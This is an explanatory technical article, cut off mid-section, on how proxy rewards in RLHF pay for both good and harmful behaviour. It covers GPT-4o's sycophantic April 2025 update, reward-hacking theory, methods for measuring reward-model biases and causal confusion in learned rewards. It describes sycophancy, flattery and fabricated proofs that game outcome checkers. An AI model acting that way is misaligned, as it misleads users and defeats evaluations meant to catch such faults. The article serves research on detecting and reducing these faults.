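# Reward signals that pay for both good and harmful behaviour: how to separate and penalise the harmful part

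## How one reward comes to pay for good and harm at once

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots, by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ideally the number would be the *true reward*, which is how good the output really is by the standard the developers care about. They can seldom measure that directly, so they train on a *proxy reward*, a score they can compute for every output, such as a user's rating or a prediction of which of two answers a person would choose. A proxy usually rewards much of what people want and some things they do not want. For instance, users approve of both good answers and flattery. The *harmful component* of a proxy is the part that rewards behaviour that lowers the true reward. The proxy combines this part with the rest in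 a single number.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of this in one of the company's own models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which people used through ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it endorsed what users believed or wanted to hear even when that was wrong or unwise. The model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

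OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

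OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

Before launch, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on those. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later said was wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing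 instructions that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version.

### From people's choices to a trained policy

The model in training is a *policy*, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each output y for each prompt x. The proxy reward is R(x,y), and the true reward is R\*(x,y).

Where nobody can write the proxy down as a rule, developers learn it from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the developers fit a network, the *reward model*, to those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, by which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

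P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(R(x,y) − R(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores have even odds of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison records only which answer won, not the reason it won.

Developers then train the policy to score well without straying too far from where it started. They keep a copy of the model from before reward training, the *reference policy* π_ref, and charge the new policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of log(π/π_ref). For each prompt the policy is to maximise

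E_π[R(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase the reward, and the stronger the optimisation.

*Best-of-N* is a simpler way to use a reward that requires no training. It draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising N increases the pressure towards high scores, which is mild at best-of-2 and strong at best-of-1000.

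Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* how this happens with rewards. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. When this proxy score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, the result is called *reward hacking*.

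### Three kinds of mixture

A *feature* is any measurable property of an output, such as its length, the confidence it expresses, or whether it agrees with the user. A reward can reinforce both good and harmful behaviour in at least three ways, which differ in how hard they are to fix.

Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone, along with formatting, among the cues that consistently won human approval and that policies then learn to exploit. People who know an answer tend to write it with assurance, so tone and quality are correlated in the data, and a reward model fitted to the preferred answers can end up rewarding either. Tone is then a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with quality but does not itself make an answer better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict test: a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend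 on it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. A reward model could in principle stop rewarding such a feature and lose nothing. In practice, an authoritative tone does harm once a policy has learned to use it in wrong answers, because readers are then more likely to believe them.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can look just like one that matters.

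Length is a *partly informative feature*, one that improves outputs in some cases and worsens or merely pads them in others. A longer answer about how to rewire a lamp safely may be better because it has room for a step that a short answer left out, but extra sentences in an answer about the capital of Peru are padding. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard example because it contributes directly to quality through completeness but is also linked to hedging, sycophancy and verbosity. Removing the effect of length from the reward gets rid of the padding, but it also removes some of the reward for thoroughness.

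In the remaining kind of mixture, the reward depends on an outcome that both good and harmful methods can reach. Suppose a checker scores a mathematical proof only by whether its final answer is correct. Wang and colleagues observe that a valid proof and an entirely fabricated argument may then receive the same score. Because the reward does not depend on how the answer was reached, it contains no separate term for fabrication that could be subtracted. If fabricating is easier than proving, optimisation will tend to favour it. Rewarding persuasion creates the same problem, because a listener's belief can change in response to sound argument or invented evidence, as Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*.

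Real rewards do not fit neatly into these kinds. User approval is an outcome that both good and flattering answers can get. But agreement with the user is also a feature of the answer, and it is partly informative about the answer's quality. Users are often right, so a model that contradicted them on principle would do more harm than good.

### What optimisation amplifies

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows what a mixed reward does to behaviour. For each prompt the best policy is

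π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

Dividing the right-hand side by Z(x), the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's outputs, turns it into probabilities. Solving the formula for R and substituting the result into the objective gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π\*). A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

On this view, training reweights the answers the model could already produce. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, then training with β = 1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 5, it is only about 1.2 times as likely. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt has no effect, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave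 that constant undetermined.

Now let g(x,y) be any feature at all. It might be length, or it might equal 1 when the answer endorses a false belief and 0 when it does not. Since π\* weights each output by exp(R/β)/Z, the average of g after training is E_ref[g · exp(R/β)]/Z. Subtracting the average of g before training leaves a covariance:

E_π\*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(R/β)) / Z.

This theorem comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). That paper defines β inversely, so a larger value means stronger optimisation; the version above follows the convention of Lamparth and colleagues. Optimisation increases a feature exactly when the feature covaries positively with exp(R/β) among the reference policy's outputs. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding the feature, if it tends to appear in outputs that score well for other reasons.

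If g is the proxy reward R, the covariance is never negative, so the proxy score goes up under training whether or not the model has improved. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of a better model. If g is the true reward R\*, the identity shows that training on the proxy helps only if R\* covaries positively with exp(R/β).

When optimisation is weak, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β and Z is close to 1, which gives a rule of thumb:

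change in g ≈ Cov_ref(g, R) / β.

The GPT-4o episode can be read as a case of covariances adding. If the total reward is a primary signal plus a signal from user feedback, then the drift in sycophancy follows the sum of its covariances with the two signals. The primary signal may penalise sycophancy, as OpenAI believes its own did, but sycophancy still increases if the user-feedback signal rewards it more than the primary signal penalises it. This can happen even though nobody has removed the safeguard. Without the weights on the two signals, nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

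The rule of thumb can mislead when optimisation is strong. In an invented example, half of a reference policy's answers to a prompt are honest and half are sycophantic. Every honest answer scores 1, while nine in ten sycophantic answers score 0 and the rest score 5. The sycophantic answers average only 0.5, so the rule of thumb predicts that sycophancy will fall. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 5, it does fall, from 50% to 49%. At β = 1 it rises to 85%, because the exponential gives far more weight to the few answers that score 5. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that rare outputs with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the drift. A developer who finds a reward safe under gentle optimisation has therefore learned little about its effects when the KL penalty is low.

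How often the reference policy already shows a behaviour matters too. For a feature that is either present or absent, the change is

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of outputs with the feature before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(R/β) among the outputs with and without it. A model that almost never endorses a false claim leaves little for the reward to amplify, unless the difference in reward is large enough to make up for it.

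Best-of-N follows a similar law. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than y. Shapira and colleagues show that selection changes the average of g by

N · Cov_ref(g, U(y)^(N−1)).

In this case, only an output's rank matters, not how far its reward exceeds the others', but a larger N still concentrates the choice on the top ranks. In the invented example, sycophancy falls from 50% to 30% with best-of-2 and rises to 96% with best-of-64. The law describes best-of-N exactly, while the formula for π\* describes an ideal that the usual training algorithms approach when the model is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size.

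### Two features and a small gain

A toy example shows how much harm a mixed reward can do. Suppose each answer varies in informativeness and in unwarranted confidence, meaning certainty beyond what the evidence supports. Under the reference policy, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.4, since more informative answers also tend to sound surer than they should. The proxy reward adds 1 per unit of informativeness and 0.5 per unit of unwarranted confidence. The true reward also adds 1 per unit of informativeness, but it subtracts 1 per unit of unwarranted confidence. Let β = 1.

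For Gaussian features and a reward that is linear in them, the optimum leaves the features' covariance matrix Σ unchanged and shifts their means by Σw/β, where w is the vector of reward weights. Lamparth and colleagues use this set-up for their closed-form examples, but do not present it as a realistic model of how chatbots learn. The sums can be done by hand. With w = (1, 0.5), informativeness rises by 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, and unwarranted confidence rises by 0.4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9. The true reward therefore rises by 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

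The comparison to make is with a policy that somebody trained on the true weights, (1, −1), at the same β.

| Reward used in training | Change in informativeness | Change in unwarranted confidence | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy (1, 0.5) | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.65 | +0.3 |
| True (1, −1) | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Training on the proxy delivers a quarter of the available improvement. The proxy-trained policy has moved further from the reference than the other policy (a KL divergence of 0.825 against 0.6), so the shortfall is not due to too little optimisation. Anyone who compared the two policies by their proxy scores would choose the wrong one, because it scores 1.65 against the other's 0.3.

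This is not strictly reward hacking, because the true reward still rose. How close it comes depends on the proxy's weight on confidence. Had that weight been 1 instead of 0.5, both features would have risen by 1.4 and the true reward would not have changed. With any larger weight, training would make the answers worse while their scores improved. The example is also more favourable than real training in one respect, because it is linear. Halving β doubles every change, so the true gain remains the same modest fraction of the proxy gain. Real reward models are not linear in features like these, so that fraction may not hold as optimisation gets stronger.

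Unwarranted confidence rises by 0.9 for two reasons. The proxy rewards confidence directly, which accounts for 0.5 of the rise. The other 0.4 comes from the proxy's legitimate reward for informativeness, which also raises confidence because the two features are correlated in the reference policy's answers.

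## Measuring what the reward pays for and what each feature does

The example of informativeness and unwarranted confidence gave both sets of weights. With a real reward, the developer has to estimate two weights for each feature: how much the proxy reward changes and how much the true reward changes when an answer gains the feature and nothing else about it changes. Here is an invented table for an assistant that advises small businesses. The proxy column is in reward-model points, and the true column is in marks out of ten from experienced advisers.

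| Feature that the answer gains | Effect on proxy reward | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| A worked example | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Headings and bold type | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Endorsement of the user's plan | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Correction of a mistake in the question | −0.3 | +0.8 |

In the endorsement row, the proxy goes up and the true reward goes down, so the proxy rewards harm. The last row shows the reverse, so training on this proxy would teach the assistant to let mistakes pass. Developers can easily overlook that kind of row because, when looking for bad behaviour, they tend to study what high-scoring answers contain, not what they lack.

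The columns are in different units, so only their signs are directly comparable. To compare sizes, the developer can divide each effect by the standard deviation of its reward. An average can also hide opposite effects in different cases. Suppose half of the users' plans are sound. Endorsing a sound plan might add 0.2 to the true reward and endorsing an unsound one might subtract 1.4, for an average of −0.6, while either endorsement adds 0.7 to the proxy reward. A developer who saw only the average might penalise all endorsement, although the fault is that the proxy rewards endorsement equally whether or not the plan is sound.

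### Why correlation misleads

The proxy column can be wrong if we fill it in by subtracting the average score of answers without a feature from the average score of answers with it, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference in average scores includes the effect of the typos as well as any effect of sentiment. The difference can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

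The toy example illustrates the size of the error. The proxy adds 0.5 per unit of unwarranted confidence, but among the reference policy's answers the proxy score rises by 0.9 per unit, because an answer that is one unit more confident is also 0.4 units more informative on average. For the same reason, the true reward falls by 0.6 per unit instead of 1. If the true reward had subtracted only 0.3 per unit of confidence, it would have risen by 0.1 per unit among these answers, and a harmful feature would have looked slightly useful.

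The correlation is still useful because, by the covariance formula given earlier, it predicts how far weak optimisation will raise a feature, provided the developer measures it on the reference policy's own answers. The causal effect shows how much of that rise the developer could prevent by no longer rewarding the feature directly. In the toy example, this was a little over half of the rise.

### Rewriting twice

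The causal quantity is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)],

where y₁ and y₀ are two versions of the same answer that differ only in that y₁ has the feature and y₀ lacks it. A dataset normally holds just one of the two. RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, has a language model write the other. The instruction is brief, for example to make a response negative in sentiment and change nothing else.

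Language models are bad at changing only one feature of a text. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting in these experiments, nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction was. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of these corrections as well as the effect of the feature. Rewriting the rewrite to restore the feature's original value, then comparing the two rewrites, avoids this because both texts have been through the rewriter's corrections.

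1. Label each response y by whether it has the feature.
2. Have the language model rewrite y so that it has the opposite value of the feature. Call the result y′.
3. Have it rewrite y′ back to the original value. Call the result y″.
4. Score y′ and y″ with the reward model. The score of y itself plays no part.
5. If y had the feature, record δ = R(x, y″) − R(x, y′). If y lacked it, record δ = R(x, y′) − R(x, y″). Either way, the version with the feature comes first.
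6. Average δ over all the responses to estimate the ATE.

Averaging over only the responses that had the feature at the start estimates how much reward they would lose without it, while averaging over the others estimates how much they would gain with it. The two estimates can differ a lot. For flattery, the second is probably more relevant because it estimates what a policy that does not yet flatter could gain by starting to.

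Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward score, so the expected effect was zero. One review with added typos scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

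They got a similar result when they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured how length affected its output. The true effect should again be about zero. They resampled the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate rose as this correlation grew, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and RATE's estimate did not change.

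The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions, and that the reward is a sum in which those changes and the feature contribute separately. Rewriting for flattery could easily break the first assumption. The rewriter will probably add a sentence to add flattery and cut one to remove it, so length changes with the direction of the rewrite and does not cancel. Comparing the lengths of the two rewrites would reveal this problem, but others only show up when someone reads the output. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, and when it had to give a sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced "annoyingly the same size". Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to repeat after correcting the instruction.

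On real reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One of the models they examined was an attempt to remove several biases, including length bias, from another model. By RATE's estimates, it had improved less than it first appeared to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

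Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist, and they found new ones related to the style of particular language models and the order of answers. A developer therefore has to measure biases in the reward model they intend to use.

### Finding features nobody thought to test

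RATE can only test a feature that somebody has named. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for unnamed features in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents such a list with a few active features from a larger set. The set had 32 features per dataset, and about four were active for any pair.

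A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in words how the responses differ. Movva and colleagues discard descriptions that fail to predict the feature's strength on other pairs. For each remaining feature they fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ),

where z is the feature's strength, ℓ is the difference in word count, and b shows how much the feature matters when length is held fixed. Together the features captured 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting people's choices, which is a lot for a description that a person can read in a few minutes.

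One of the seven datasets came from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In that dataset, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its other scores stayed about the same.

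Another dataset, Community Alignment, shows why somebody has to read the examples behind a number. Responses that stressed sustainability lost 34 points, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, and the annotators were marking the responses down for irrelevance. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability itself, even where it is relevant, such as in answers about insulating a house.

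Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them, and they control only for length. Their list is therefore best treated as candidates for a test like RATE. It can also miss features that people like. If both responses in every pair flatter the user equally, for example, the data contain no evidence about flattery.

Other methods test the trained reward model directly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose a possible bias and refine it over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. It showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing and responses with made-up content. A list drawn up by hand would probably have missed redundant spacing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates an explanation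 for the score gap in each pair that a reward model has scored, then filters the explanations with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs scored by one model, it found six suspicious patterns, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The last is hard to classify because a number may be an honest estimate or only there for show.

The tests may contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) applies automatic discovery to the preference labels in RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal identified the preferred answer with a precision of 1.00. In the questions on factual accuracy, markdown headers predicted the labels. A reward model that had only learned to score apologies highly could therefore do well on the safety questions. Relabelling the LMArena data made refusals win more often, so the gain from relabelling may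 come partly from this shortcut.

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on sparse-autoencoder features and has GPT-4o label them from the texts that activate them. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to calculation and programming. Such labels are again guesses from correlation. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and intervened, suppressing the features linked to formatting in six reward models. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of presentation, rose by 7.3 points on average without loss of overall performance. This improvement is good reason to think that the reward models had been relying on those features. The features were mostly in the early layers.

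### Measuring the effect on the true reward

Everything so far fills in the proxy column. The other column, what each feature does, is harder to fill in, but estimating it for a handful of features takes only a few hundred or a few thousand measurements, whereas training needs one for every output. A standard that is too slow or expensive for training may therefore still be practical here.

RATE doesn't require R to be a reward model, so experts can score the same pairs of rewrites without knowing which feature is being tested. The same subtraction then gives the feature's effect on their scores. This works when the experts can check the claims they read, but less well when fluent prose impresses them too.

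Delayed outcomes, such as whether a patch still works a month later or whether a customer returns with the same complaint, avoid that problem because they don't depend on how confident the answer sounded. The developer has to randomly assign users to answers with or without the feature, or the comparison will be confounded in the same way as before. Delayed outcomes are also noisy, and some arrive only after the model is no longer in use.

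An experiment with users can measure approval and consequences in the same people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 widely used models. When members of a Reddit forum had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

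In the first of two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 804 participants each read a dilemma in which human consensus held that the person was at fault. They then read a randomly chosen AI response that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the consensus, and answered from that person's point of view. In the second experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

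| Effect of the sycophantic model, compared with the other | Reading about a dilemma | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward built from their ratings would reinforce the answers that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. Collecting the ratings more carefully would not remove the problem, because the participants' ratings were sincere.

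How harmful this is depends on what we take the true reward to be. The experiments measured people's stated intentions shortly afterwards, not their actions. The first experiment had an outside verdict that the person was in the wrong, so becoming more certain of being right was clearly harmful. There was no such verdict on the participants' own conflicts. The researchers had asked for conflicts similar to ones in which people usually judge the writer to be at fault, but some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

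The experiments also compared whole styles of response, so more than one feature varied at once. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and considered their point of view less, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the effect. This matters to a developer because rewarding consideration of the other side is a different remedy from penalising agreement. Rewriting the responses to vary one feature at a time would help to separate their effects.

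### Which errors matter once training starts

A table with both columns filled in shows where the proxy and the true reward disagree. It does not show which disagreements will affect a policy in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine this for policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train a language model on a reward. These raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of the rest. In the simplest case they analyse, each output y has its own adjustable score inside the policy, its logit, and the logit changes at the rate

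π(y) · (R(y) − V),

where V is the policy's average proxy reward. The gap between R(y) and V sets the direction. The factor π(y) means that an output the policy already produces often moves much faster than a rare one.

Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer with true reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre answer with reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and many bad answers with reward −1 that share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, about 26 times more slowly. The policy shifts towards the mediocre answer, the excellent one becomes even rarer, and progress stalls. If a faulty proxy instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average drops to −0.98, the mediocre answer's logit begins to fall, and the excellent answer's logit is the only one that grows, at 0.0198. The error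 therefore helps, and Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Errors of this type are *beneficial* in their classification. An error is usually *benign* if the policy hardly ever produces the output, or if the wrong score is still below the policy's initial average score, because the output then gains no probability.

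*Harmful* errors include cases where a bad output outscores the best one. Less obviously, they also include cases where a bad output scores below the best but above the average and is more common than the best. A flattering answer can therefore do damage even when it scores lower than the best honest answer, if it still scores fairly well and is much more common.

Errors on rare outputs can be benign over a limited period of training, even though rare outputs with very high rewards can eventually reverse the direction of a drift, as shown earlier. The earlier result concerns the end point of optimisation, given by the formula for π\*, whereas Shang and colleagues describe the path for a limited time. In their theorem, the probability below which an output is safe to ignore shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A rare, over-rewarded behaviour that did no harm in a short run may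 therefore take over in a long one. Rarity offers no such protection under best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring output as soon as it appears among the N samples.

Part of the theory held for a real model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. The reward was either half a point for each constraint or one point only for meeting both. When the model began much better at one constraint than the other, half-points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Both rewards tended to work when it began about equally good at each. In some cases with uneven starts, though, the half-points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

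They also used the classification to improve the usual test of a reward model, *ranking accuracy*, which is the share of examples in which the preferred answer y⁺ gets a higher score than every rejected answer y⁻. Their *harm-aware accuracy* counts an example as correct if

max R(x, y⁻) < max{R(x, y⁺), V(x)},

where V(x) is the starting policy's average proxy reward on the prompt, estimated from samples. It forgives a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below that average. The same reward model can thus get different marks for different policies.

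To test whether the harm-aware measure predicts training results, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and recorded how much the true reward rose. The measure usually correlated better with the rise than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually sacrificed less true reward. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting the examples by how probable their outputs were did not consistently help, although probability is important in the theory. The "true" reward was another reward model, ArmoRM, so the results show agreement with ArmoRM, although the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

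Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts did, which suggests that a fixed test set may bear little resemblance to what a policy later writes. With correlations this weak, someone choosing between reward models will probably learn more by briefly training a small policy on each and measuring both columns of the table again on its outputs.

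## Deciding whether the harmful part can be separated

Once a developer knows that a proxy rewards something harmful, they need to find out whether they can remove the harm without losing the good behaviour. That depends on what they can learn about the reward from the available data, and on how the harmful feature relates to quality.

### What comparisons can reveal

Suppose that in a set of comparisons every correct answer sounds assured and every wrong answer sounds hesitant. One reward gives 2 points for correctness and none for assurance, a second gives 1 point for each, and a third gives none for correctness and 2 for assurance. All three score the correct answer 2 points higher than the wrong one, so they all predict that people will choose it about 88% of the time. Collecting more comparisons of this kind therefore cannot distinguish between the three rewards.

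The difference appears when a policy begins to write confident wrong answers, which score 0, 1 or 2 depending on the reward. To find out which reward is right, the developer could ask people to compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one. People should choose the correct answer 88% of the time if only correctness counts, 50% if correctness and confidence count equally, and 12% if only confidence counts.

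A reward is *partially identifiable* when the data narrow down the possible rewards without singling one out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains undetermined given unlimited data of several kinds. The result for comparisons is more encouraging than the example suggests. If people compare all possible outputs and choose between them by the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the true reward, the only unknown left is a constant for each prompt, which has no effect on training.

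How often people mistakenly choose the worse of two answers indicates the size of the gap in reward between them. If people choose the worse answer 40% of the time, the gap must be small, and if they choose it 5% of the time, the gap must be large. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show only the order of the answers. That would be enough for best-of-N, which uses only ranks, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gap matters.

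In real preference data, people compare only a small sample of outputs, and optimisation moves the policy towards outputs outside that sample, where the data barely constrain the reward. Adding new kinds of comparison can fill these gaps. People's choices also reflect tastes that aren't part of the true reward. If they like flattery, unlimited comparisons will give a very precise estimate of a reward that favours flattery. Correcting a taste that all the judges share requires information from another source.

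### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how serious the problem can be. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then trained a policy on that reward model.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
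|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each reward model gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the training algorithm did not cause the problem. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward was based on movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching data, speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the robot learned to spin.

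Deleting irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between position and reward. In another version of the feeding task, removing information about the food from the reward model's inputs cut success from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. A reward model may therefore need information that the policy does not.

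Scratching was the hardest task to fix. More data, a larger network and perfectly stated preferences all failed to produce a policy that could do it. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. This input combined information about contact, movement and force that the reward model already had but had not learned to combine.

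Later work has studied the same problem, including in language models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion* and notes that it can lead an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model used the phrase on about 93% of test prompts. But in their prompt template the user always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is always true. A reward model that learned to ignore the phrase might still reward agreement with users who are wrong.

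### Three causal graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Assured tone, length and agreement with the user have different graphs, and each graph requires different evidence.

For an assured tone, the graph is

knowledge of the subject → correct content → true reward

knowledge of the subject → assured tone → people's choices

People's choices also depend on the content. Tone and quality go together because they share a cause, but tone does not affect the true reward. Showing this requires an intervention, such as having experts score RATE's pairs of rewrites, which should differ in tone but not in content. Training the reward model on comparisons in which tone and correctness don't go together would also teach it to distinguish them.

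Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when a reward model can learn this without rewritten pairs. They prove that a model can recover the factors behind the text that are independent of the spurious feature, provided the developer can label that feature and it varies enough. The developer can then train the reward on those factors alone.

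Without such labels, they rely on differences between the people who judge the answers. Suppose every judge's choices depend on all the factors that matter, plus a few irrelevant ones. If no irrelevant factor sways every judge, the factors they all share are the ones that matter. But flattery may well sway them all. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers higher on average, and if nearly everyone shares that taste, hiring more judges will not reveal it.

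For length, the graph has two routes to the true reward:

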